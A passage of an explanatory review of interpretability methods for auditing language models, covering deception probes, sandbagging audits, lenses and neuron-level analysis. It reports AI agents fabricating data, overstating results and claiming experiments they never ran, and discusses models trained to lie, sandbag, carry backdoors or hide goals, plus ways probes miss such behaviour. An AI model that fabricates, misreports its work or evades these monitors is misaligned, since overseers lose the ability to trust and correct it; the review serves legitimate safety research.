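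Results on well-known circuits are less informative, because the agent's underlying model may have seen the answers in training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) compared an agent's explanations with published ones for six circuits. The agent seemed competitive, but its underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published studies and could guess other answers from superficial clues. Letting the agent design its own experiments was not consistently better than giving the same model a fixed set of results to interpret.

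Some of the published answers were also doubtful. One study had described an attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 texts, that token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. On a new model, neither an outsider nor the agent has published answers to compare with, so high scores on well-known circuits are a poor guide to how the agent will perform.

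Giving the agent more structure seems to help. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a library of 32 interpretability methods and a separate agent that checks whether conclusions still hold with other methods, datasets or models. Human experts and an AI judge both found that it reproduced experiments from 16 papers more reliably than Claude Code. People still set the research goals and the criteria for success.

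### Improving the tools themselves

Agents can also work on the design of SAEs. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026), Chanin asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve an SAE on artificial data with known features. After Claude had worked overnight, the SAE's score for detecting those features (F1, where 1 is perfect) had risen from 0.88 to 0.95. With occasional suggestions from Chanin, it reached 0.97 within another day, matching a probe trained on the right answers. One of the improvements came from a 2010 paper that Chanin had never heard of.

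The task suited an agent unusually well because each training run took about 20 minutes and produced a clear score based on the known true features. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, and Chanin estimates that properly testing one design change on one can easily cost more than $1,000. Early results on real models were mixed, and one version of the 2010 method seemed to fail. The agent may have found changes that suit this particular artificial dataset, or it may have been lucky after trying so many ideas.

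Claude was also too confident about its results. In one case, a bug kept its code from testing an idea, but Claude reported that the idea didn't work. It found the mistake only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running.

### Checking an agent's work

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) describes similar problems from several months of using agents for interpretability. One agent couldn't download a dataset, so it made up data showing the trend it expected. Others presented poor results as promising, or accepted 100% accuracy that was caused by a bug. Software developers can run tests to see whether an agent's code works, but research has no equivalent test for whether a conclusion is right. Human checking had therefore become the main bottleneck.

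Goodfire's engineers reduced the problem by having a second agent criticise the first one's work. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a system that examines an interpretability study's code and data as well as its written report. The system agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time and found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. Reading the code is essential because agents sometimes describe experiments they never ran. One agent in the group's *MechEvalAgent* post claimed to have run ablations, but its code showed that it hadn't.

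A non-expert can do some of the checking too. They can ask the agent to begin with a problem with a known answer, such as finding the refusal direction in a small chat model, and look at the raw numbers for the control texts, where the mistakes with the Portuguese and clinical features were obvious. Running several agents separately on the same question also helps, although agents built on the same language model may overlook the same problems. It takes more experience to suspect that a result depends on the length of the texts, or that steering failed because it began one sentence too early.

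## When is a simple probe enough?

Someone who already knows what they are looking for may not need an SAE at all. To detect lying, for example, they can record a model's activations while it lies and while it answers honestly, then train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. The simplest such classifier is a linear probe:

s = w·h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here h is an activation, and w is a list of numbers of the same length that defines a direction in activation space. The score s measures how far the activation lies along that direction, b is an offset, and p is the probability of lying computed from the score. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 on the lies and close to 0 on the honest answers. A penalty on large values of w keeps the probe from memorising its examples. This method is logistic regression. A cruder method uses the difference between the two sets' average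 activations as w, as Kissane and colleagues did for refusal.

### Building a lie detector

The best-known lie detector of this kind comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who described it in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They built it for Llama 3.3 70B. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, set out the recipe and tried 2,000 variations of it, mainly on Gemma 2 9B. It has five steps:

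1. Write contrasting examples. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other a deceptive one. The same short statement, such as a fact about blue whales, follows both. A training set has about 200 facts.
2. Record the activations at one layer for every token of the statement except the last five. The model hasn't yet reached the part that makes the statement true or false, so the two sets of activations differ only because of the instruction.
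3. Fit w and b.
4. Choose a threshold. The builder averages the scores over each answer, does the same for a set of ordinary conversations, and sets the threshold so that only 1% of those conversations exceed it.
5. Test the probe on lies unlike the training examples. Apollo's tests included a model that concealed insider trading and one that deliberately did badly on an evaluation.

Researchers usually report the result as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Apollo reported values between 0.96 and 0.999. *Cross Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduced these values exactly from Apollo's released scores.

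### What a probe costs and what it misses

A probe for one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking has 7,169 parameters, while an SAE with 131,072 features has 1.9 billion. The probe also needs much less text. If the 400 training examples have 50 tokens each and the builder sets the threshold using 1,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, recording the activations at the speed Goodfire reached takes about 37 seconds on one eight-GPU node, which is less time than loading the model. The recording costs about 20 cents, compared with about $1,300 for the SAE.

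A probe can be small because it learns only one distinction. A probe trained to detect lies won't reveal that a coding model cheats on its tests unless the cheating happens to produce activations similar to those for lying. Someone has to suspect the cheating and collect examples before building a probe for it.

The examples may also differ in ways the builder didn't intend. Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of the two prompts accounted for about 71% of the variation in how well probes worked, on both Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B. The layer, the set of facts and the choice of tokens each accounted for less than 6%. A builder who wants to improve a probe should therefore probably spend most of their time on the prompts.

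### A good ranking can still miss most lies

An investigator needs a threshold as well as a ranking, and the threshold is easy to get wrong. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated Apollo's work in *Did you lie?* and found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judged whole answers by their average score. When they corrected the threshold to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, the share of lies caught in Apollo's role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

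*AgentDecept* (2026) gives a more extreme example. It ran transcripts of Gemini agents through an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a probe to detect falsified results. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the falsifying transcripts when allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when allowed 1%.

Even a 1% false positive rate can produce many false alarms. If an investigator scans 10,000 conversations of which 20 contain lies, a probe that catches 73% of the lies will flag about 15 of them along with 100 honest conversations. That is manageable if somebody can read all 115, but a flag alone would be a poor basis for accusing a model of lying in any one conversation.

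### Different kinds of lies

Probes trained on one kind of deception often fail on another. Natarajan and colleagues tested deception probes on ten datasets. The probe trained with Apollo's default prompts had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative reached only 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this overstates the probes' performance because the researchers picked them after seeing the results. On one dataset, in which models lie under pressure about facts they know, the default probe scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing. A probe trained with prompts about lying under pressure scored 0.697.

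The LessWrong post tested transfer on five models of 1 to 9 billion weights. Probes had an average AUROC between 0.88 and 0.91 when trained and tested on the same dataset, but averaged 0.468 over 30 tests on a different dataset. Probes trained on role-playing ranked deliberately poor test answers almost backwards, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273. Format may explain some of this, since one dataset has free-form dialogues and the other has multiple-choice answers. The post trained its probes on the test datasets instead of on contrasting instructions, so the result doesn't contradict Apollo's. The small models were also reading text that Llama 3.3 70B had written, so they weren't lying themselves.

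### Models trained to lie

In most of these tests, researchers tell the model to lie. An investigator is more interested in a model that learned to lie in training, and Cooney and colleagues compared the two cases. They first prompted 31 open-weight models, with 2 billion to a trillion weights, to lie about trivia. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. The Apollo-style probe had a median score of 0.84 and tended to do better on more capable models. It also scored 0.84 on Kimi K2.6.

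To study trained lying, Cooney and colleagues needed models that believed the opposite of what they told users. A model trained to repeat a falsehood might have come to believe it, or might produce it as a reflex, and in either case a probe that finds no lie is right. They therefore trained 13 model organisms whose visible reasoning mentions the hidden fact. One of them reasons that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, then tells the user it has no information about their gender.

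On these models, the Apollo-style probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, barely better than guessing. A new probe the researchers built, which reads the activation where the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both had an AUROC of 0.75, so the Apollo-style probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, and much of its failure came from the threshold. A language model that read the visible reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies that were apparent in that reasoning.

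### Larger probes on larger models

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) obtained much better results in *Telling FIBS* with far more training data. Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and the probes were still improving as the training set grew to its full size. If the transcripts average 1,000 tokens, recording them on Kimi K2 Thinking would cost about $70, far less than an SAE.

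One study tested how well probes catch agents working on a hidden task that the user hadn't asked for. It compared simple linear probes, averaged over several layers, with more complex ones that combine information from many layers and tokens. On most of the larger models, all the designs had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other, so a linear probe was nearly enough. The exception was Kimi K3, where the linear probe scored 0.89 and the two most complex designs scored 0.98. On Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the hidden work than a Kimi K3 monitor that read the agent's actions, with both raising false alarms on 1% of innocent steps. But the agents had explicit instructions to do the hidden task, and an agent that chose it independently might have different activations.

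Linear probes also did well on a fault that wasn't created for the test. Models developed in China often repeat the government's position on politically sensitive questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked six of these models 90 such questions. For all but the smallest model, every type of probe separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The task was made easier by using only answers that a judge model had rated as clearly false or clearly truthful.

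They then tested probes on the kinds of model organisms where Cooney and colleagues' probes had failed, plus one of their own. The most complex probe reached AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight. But a much simpler method, asking the model whether it had responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", did equally well. Its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. In this test, the follow-up question may have mattered more than the probe.

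The model organism they added secretly promotes a fictional cloud company, but only to business customers. The probe detected 94% of the model's false denials when the system prompt described the user as a business customer, but only 2% when it described a free user. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to a free user. An outsider who never tried a business-customer prompt would therefore get a falsely reassuring result, even with an excellent probe.

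### Does the model know it is being tested?

A model might behave well because it recognises a test, so investigators would also like a probe that detects this recognition. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on six open-weight models to separate ordinary user conversations from benchmark questions. For every model, the probe at the best layer reached an AUROC above 0.7. The models rarely wrote that they were being tested, and a judge found no sign of it in at least 93.9% of outputs. Steering the models along the probe's direction made them mention being tested more often, so the direction has some influence on what they write.

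Benchmark questions also look different from ordinary conversations, so a probe could separate them without detecting any awareness of a test. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) raises this objection. In Olmo 3, the difference was already present in the base model, before any chat training, as one would expect if the probe partly detects types of text.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested probes on the harder task of predicting whether a model would output a particular marker, using activations from just before it began to reason. The best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. One probe built from contrasting examples scored 0.931 on one benchmark and worse than chance on another. The best layer to probe may also vary, since *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight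 Language Models* (2026) reports that the depth of the signal changes with model size. For now, a low score from a test-awareness probe is weak evidence that a model believes it is in real use.

### Probes compared with SAEs

The builder can also train the same logistic regression on the strengths of an SAE's features instead of on the activation itself. If the probe relies on a few well-labelled features, the builder can see what it has learned. But the SAE discards part of the activation, and the concept may not have a good feature of its own, as with refusal in Kissane and colleagues' web-text SAE.

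*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes with simple probes on a large collection of classification tasks, under difficult conditions such as few training examples or wrong labels. SAE probes won on some datasets, but on average they did worse than ordinary logistic regression in every condition. Adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent gain. Simple methods also did about as well as SAEs at finding misleading patterns and mislabelled examples in datasets.

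Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025, when linear probes beat SAEs at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training data. Partly because of this result, the team, which had built Gemma Scope, gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

The main reply is that these tests measured the wrong use of SAEs. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) accepts that SAEs may be worse for acting on known concepts. In the tests that SAEs failed, the researchers chose the concept in advance. SAEs may be more useful for finding concepts that researchers haven't thought of, such as an unsuspected bias in a model's decisions. A probe can't find these, because someone would first have to label examples of the concept. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the team that ran the classification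 tests, also says that better SAEs might prove useful and that it is reasonable to keep working on them.

This defence seems right about the division of labour, but it doesn't show that current SAEs are good at discovery. In a test on artificial data, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. An investigator who relies on such an SAE could miss most of the features. A sensible way to combine the tools is to use an SAE to find candidate features, then collect examples of anything suspicious and train a probe on them.

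### Searching for models that underperform on purpose

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave probes to people who didn't know which models were sandbagging. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could, which might hide a dangerous ability. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests. A second team had to identify those two models and the tests on which they underperformed. It received the weights and the test transcripts but no information about the training, which is close to an outsider's position. For comparison, it also had Llama 3.1 8B, which it knew to be harmless.

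In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours and couldn't train the models. They classified only one of the five correctly. They were more than 90% confident that each of the three harmless models was underperforming, and the one model they recommended for release, Cedar, was an underperformer. They relied mainly on reading transcripts with the help of AI agents and on trying prompts that might raise the scores. Both methods produced false alarms. One harmless model was Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing, and the investigators still found its behaviour suspicious.

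Their Apollo-style probes gave better evidence. Cedar's deception scores were high on many tests, at both a middle layer and the last one, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. The investigators noticed this but didn't trust it, partly because the probes had raised several false alarms:

- Two of the models, one of them harmless, overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions. The probes responded to these habits, and the investigators found no clean way to correct for them.
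- Another harmless model looked suspicious compared with a small set of ordinary conversations. The effect disappeared when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set.

The probe for Oak, the second underperformer, didn't work at all. The investigators tested it by telling the model to underperform, a check any outsider could copy. The model's deception scores didn't rise, so they disregarded the probe. After the game, the researchers trained probes specifically on deliberate underperformance. These were about as useful as the deception probes and also missed Oak.

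The UK's AI Security Institute, which led the project, considers white-box methods significantly more promising than black-box ones. The game had ten models, counting a practice round, and one team of investigators, which is too few to estimate how often probes would succeed.

The investigators didn't use SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken too long. Afterwards, the researchers tried Goodfire's existing SAE on Cedar and Oak, both versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the most active features had suggestive labels, such as programming errors, hedging and refusal. But on the same tests, the most active feature in the original Llama was one for refusing unethical requests, even though the model hadn't refused anything. An investigator could easily have mistaken that feature for a sign of sandbagging. The researchers disagreed about whether SAEs would have helped.

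The most effective method needed the weights but no interpretability tool. In the second phase, the investigators had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They fine-tuned a model on one correct answer from a stronger model and checked whether its test score jumped. They identified Cedar this way and cleared one harmless model, but they became less suspicious of Oak, so their total rose only to two out of five. They hadn't had time to train Oak on the test where it underperformed, and later analysis showed that doing so would have raised its score by about 35 percentage points. False alarms were still a problem, because one of the harmless models improved by 10 points on a science test, and so did Llama 3.1 8B on a set of reasoning tasks.

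## Can a model be read without training a tool first?

The investigators in the sandbagging game had no time to train SAEs. Other methods use only parts the model already has, such as its neurons or the matrix that turns its last activation into words.

### The logit lens

At the end of every run, the model multiplies its final activation by an unembedding matrix, W_U, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step to an activation h from a middle layer:

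logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here norm is the model's own rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens, which gives a rough idea of the output the model is computing. An outsider needs only a few lines of code and the prompt they want to study.

The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing at every layer. Suppose activations have two dimensions, and W_U maps the direction (0, 1) to "rugby" and (1, 0) to "the". If a middle layer represents rugby as (1, 0) and later layers turn this into (0, 1), the logit lens gives the wrong word at the middle layer. If we ignore the rescaling, the activation (2, 0) gives "the" a score of 2 and "rugby" a score of 0. Errors like this are more common in early layers, because more layers follow them.

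### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by measuring what the later layers do. For each layer ℓ, it computes a matrix:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Each entry is the amount by which one number in the final activation changes when one number at layer ℓ changes slightly. The average covers a thousand prompts, every token position t in them, and every position t′ from t onwards. It therefore picks up words the model might write later as well as the next one. Averaging also removes effects that are specific to a single prompt. The Jacobian lens is then

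lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(ℓ) · h))

In the toy example, J turns (2, 0) into (0, 2), so "rugby" correctly gets the score of 2. If J changes nothing, the formula reduces to the logit lens. J must be computed once per layer, which requires no labels or training. An older method, the tuned lens, trains a map for each layer to predict the model's final output. Anthropic's researchers found that it tends to show the final answer early and miss the intermediate steps.

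They mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test, they told it to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Halfway through copying the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in early layers, "nine" in later ones and "seven" later still.

The words in the lens also affect what the model writes. After Sonnet 4.5 silently chose soccer as its sport, replacing the soccer direction with the rugby direction made it answer "Rugby". Across many categories, swaps like this put the new item among the model's five most likely words in 88% of trials.

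The lens finds only concepts that match a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the model. A combination of a few lens directions never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in activations. The lens might also completely miss a habit that the model never represents as something it could say.

### The Jacobian lens on open models

Anthropic published a set of commentaries on the paper by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. One of them, by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, describes how his group replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, using 25 prompts instead of a thousand. They also fitted a lens for Qwen3.5-397B from four prompts, which took about an hour on eight H200s, or about $21 at $2.60 per GPU-hour. The lens seemed to work, though they didn't check it thoroughly.

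Small models need even less hardware. *JLence*, an open-source project, rebuilt the method on a Mac with 64 GB of memory for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models of up to 9 billion weights. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides ready-made lenses for eight models, and Neuronpedia has hosted others since July 2026.

The lens also seems more reproducible than an SAE. In Elie's agent-run experiments, two independent fits for the same model had a similarity of about 0.997, on a scale where 1 means identical geometry. Two different models compared at the same depth scored between 0.5 and 0.7. But the result still depends on the text used for the average.

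### What a neuron computes

The Jacobian lens reads the residual stream, where the contributions of many neurons are added together. An investigator can also look at the neurons one at a time. Most recent open-weight models use a design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron has three lists of weights, g, u and w:

a = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)

output = a × w

SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x)) acts as a gate that is open for positive scores and nearly closed for strongly negative ones. Suppose the gate score g·h is 3 and u·h is 2. SiLU(3) is about 2.86, so the neuron's activation a is about 2.86 × 2 = 5.7, and the neuron adds 5.7 × w to the residual stream. If u·h is −2 instead, it adds −5.7 × w. If the gate score is −3, the activation is only about 0.3 in size, whether u·h is 2 or −2.

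A SwiGLU neuron can therefore do two jobs, one when its activation is positive and one when it is negative. Researchers call these its poles and often describe them separately. The neuron writes along the same line in both cases because w never changes.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

A famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Goodfire researcher Cammarata, cites two results from 2023. In a small one-layer model at Anthropic, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure. The usual view, as Anthropic summed it up, is that each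 concept involves many neurons and each neuron is involved in many concepts.

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic pointed out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that earlier work mostly described the texts that activate a neuron and ignored what the neuron adds to the model's output. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also on text about the Gospel writer John. Reading the neuron's output with the Jacobian lens shows that it adds "John" in both cases. An automated description based on the activating texts didn't mention the name.

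A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. The direction w kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, but most of them represented concepts related to the fact.

The "John" neuron is easy to describe, but an investigator would learn little from seeing it active. They would have to look at other neurons to find out whether the model is representing password cracking or the Bible.

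### How many neurons matter on each token?

Goodfire published its technical results two weeks before Shone and Dunlap's post. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion weights. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%.

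A small rise in average loss can hide large damage on a few tokens. If the original loss was 2 nats per token (a unit based on natural logarithms), a 2.9% rise adds 0.058 nats. Spread evenly, that increase lowers the probability of the correct token by about 6%. If it all falls on one token in a hundred, the correct token's probability at those positions drops by a factor of about 330. A rare behaviour could therefore depend on weak activations without affecting the average much.

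The test also left out the shared expert, which runs on every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) included it and found that Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together gives the same loss with 12%.

The same critics then measured 23 open models, allowing each model's loss to rise by 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed more neurons per token but a smaller share of their total. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

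All 286,000 could still be readable, but nobody can read that many descriptions for every token, so an investigator would have to pick out the few that matter for the behaviour in question. That may be feasible, since according to inneratom-ai, the research lab Transluce showed in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse and faithful to the model.

Neurons in experts look unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. The critics also found that, in two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method, rather than the router, sorted the tokens into groups. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models may therefore come from the sorting. The critics haven't run this check on the model Goodfire used, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

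### How good are the descriptions?

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. They report three main tests of these descriptions:

- In detection, a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- In simulation, a model used the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token. The researchers ablated the neuron and put the predicted values in its place, which recovered 73% of the damage that the test could restore.
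- In synthesis, a model wrote new text based on the description. The text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is easy when the comparison passages are random. If a neuron is active on mentions of Colorado, the description "American states" would do about as well as "Colorado", because few random passages mention any American state. Passages about Utah and Nevada would be a harder comparison. An accuracy of 95% may also be too low for searching a large collection of text. If the neuron is active in one passage in a thousand, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the others, there will be about 50 false alarms for every real case.

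Simulation is more demanding, because the predicted values have to work inside the model. But the 73% is a share of the most the test could restore. If ablation did 10 units of damage and the test could restore at most 8, the description would have recovered 5.8 of the 10. The 73% also covers only the neuron's strongest activity. Tigges and colleagues say that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd, and that descriptions are more precise there. Synthesis has a similar limit, since one very effective text doesn't rule out a second function that the description misses.

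Cammarata's figures come from a preliminary audit of another model, Qwen3-32B. About 90% of the poles had a single main job, though many also had minor, related uses. Roughly 7% had two related jobs, and researchers can't yet explain the other 2% to 4%. These shares depend on judgements about how much weak activity to count and which jobs are related. The Titanic neuron, for example, seemed to have unrelated jobs until a closer look showed that it was often active just before "boat". Cammarata warns against treating the total as precise.

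Cammarata says that when a neuron seems to respond to unrelated patterns, the usual cause is recursive generalization, in which the neuron starts with one pattern and adds related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This explains how the neuron came to have several uses, and it is much less alarming than a random mixture. I'm less sure that it makes the neuron easy to use, because someone who sees it active still has to work out which pattern is responsible.

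The essay reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights, including Kimi K3, and leaves the details to the companion paper. But as inneratom-ai points out, the sparsity figures in that paper all come from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so the claim about Kimi K3 has much less published support. The same critics plan a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

### The case for superposition

People train SAEs largely because they expect superposition, but Cammarata argues that the original evidence for it was misread. In InceptionV1, an early image model, a car concept seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons so that later layers could recover it. A re-examination found no later neuron that read that combination of neurons. Changing the architecture, but not the size or data, also made 99% to 100% of the neurons in the model's last layer easy to interpret.

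Superposition can also affect the connections between concepts. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies connections that exist only because many concepts share a small space. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) finds such connections in a trained one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream.

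One example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The strongest connection on the direct path from "IN" to the output is to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so the connection only makes predictions worse.

Chance alone can produce strong connections. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.06, but this model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and among that many random directions, the best match with any given one will overlap by more than 0.2. The model can still work with a bad connection if other paths reliably outweigh it.

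Turner and colleagues rewrote the whole model, which has 2.9 million weights, as 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. But a connection's size poorly predicted whether it helped. About 48% of a random sample had a helpful effect on average. Discarding the harmful ones would still leave tens of millions of connections to interpret.

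The researchers replaced the MLP's neurons with learned features because they believed the neurons were polysemantic. They never tested Goodfire's claim, so their result doesn't settle whether neurons are readable. It is more relevant to what an outsider does after describing the neurons. An outsider who looks only at the weights might find a strong link from a "failing test" neuron to a "delete file" neuron and suspect the model of covering up its mistakes, even if the two neurons are never active together. They would need to run the model on real text to see whether the link is ever used.

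Goodfire's results weaken the argument that neurons must be hopelessly mixed because they look mixed. The results provide less evidence about weak activations, where mixing would be harder to notice. Weak activations could matter more in dense models, since the largest Gemma 3 needed over a fifth of its neurons to keep its loss within a limit that Qwen's experts met with 7.8%.

### What would change for outsiders

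If the neuron view holds, outsiders don't need to worry about random seeds. Every copy of Llama 3.1 8B has the same neurons in the same places, which means two groups can compare findings on neuron 2760 of layer 28. Fine-tuning usually keeps the numbering too, so an investigator can compare a model with its earlier version neuron by neuron.

The choice of text would still matter, because the neurons' descriptions depend on it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) objects that interpretability is meant to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, including in situations unlike the training data. A neuron with a tidy description on ordinary text may do something else in those situations. Tigges and colleagues' own examples include a Colorado neuron with a rare second use for tornadoes. An SAE trained on the wrong text may have no feature for cheating.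 The neurons that contribute to cheating would be in the model whatever text was used, but they might have harmless labels.

The main cost would move from training to labelling. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, with about 918,000 poles in total. At the rate estimated earlier for SAE features, describing them all would take 210 GPU-hours and cost about $550. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 72 million neurons, which would take 33,000 GPU-hours and cost about $86,000. Using agents to run experiments on each neuron would cost more. It would be much cheaper to describe only the neurons that are active when the model misbehaves. Some of the work is already done for popular small models, since Neuronpedia's November 2026 release included 1.3 million community explanations.

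An outsider can even start without descriptions. *Neuron Persona Library* steered Qwen3-8B with each of its 442,368 neurons, once in each direction, and asked "Who are you?". The added vector was up to 1.25 times as long as a typical activation. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, in one case a smallpox virus. When the project repeated 580 clear cases under different batch layouts, 536 gave the same result. But the project used only one prompt, and steering this strongly may produce effects that the neuron never has in normal use.

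### Has anyone traced misbehaviour this way?

Anthropic has used the Jacobian lens to read its own models. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" inside a model trained to exploit flaws in reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" inside one trained to write malicious code. It has also helped reveal behaviour that nobody planned. In safety tests, it showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" that were absent from the model's output. Sometimes it showed "fake" or "fictional", and ablating those concepts could bring out harmful behaviour that the model hadn't otherwise displayed.

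*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) is the clearest attempt to read open-weight models through their neurons without training a tool first. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using each neuron's description, the texts that activate it, and Jacobian lens readings of its outputs. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the models with these neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

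Shone and Dunlap also compared fine-tuned models with their base versions, neuron by neuron. Some of the models had backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour), some had emergent misalignment, and others had picked up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and fine-tuning appeared to reuse functions the neurons already had. These are all model organisms, meaning models deliberately trained to have such faults, so the result doesn't show that the method would find a fault that arose by accident.

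Another of their tests used public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped to show how. Here too, the investigators had the models from before that training. Someone who suspects a fault in Kimi K3.1 Pro can compare it with Kimi K3, but if the fault is already in the earliest published weights, there is no earlier version to compare with.

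## Do the features outsiders find explain misbehavior that is already known?

Outsiders have the best chance of explaining a fault when they already know what it is and can compare the model with a version that lacks it. Emergent misalignment meets both conditions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Fine-tuning on other narrow tasks, such as giving bad medical advice, has the same effect. Anyone can reproduce the fault in an open-weight model, look for features that changed, and test whether the misbehaviour depends on them.

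### Ten features in Llama and ten in Qwen

*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, by Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen, did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The method had five steps:

1. Train SAEs on the healthy model at every fourth layer. Each SAE had 131,072 features and learned from 500 million activations.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on bad medical advice until it misbehaves on other subjects too.
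3. Run both versions on the same medical questions, record the activation just before each answer begins, and subtract one average from the other: δ = mean(h_faulty) − mean(h_healthy).
4. Compare δ with the direction of every feature and keep the 200 with the highest cosine similarity.
5. Steer with each of the 200 and measure how much more likely the model becomes to choose unethical answers to 32 multiple-choice questions. One asks what to do with a lost wallet containing $500.

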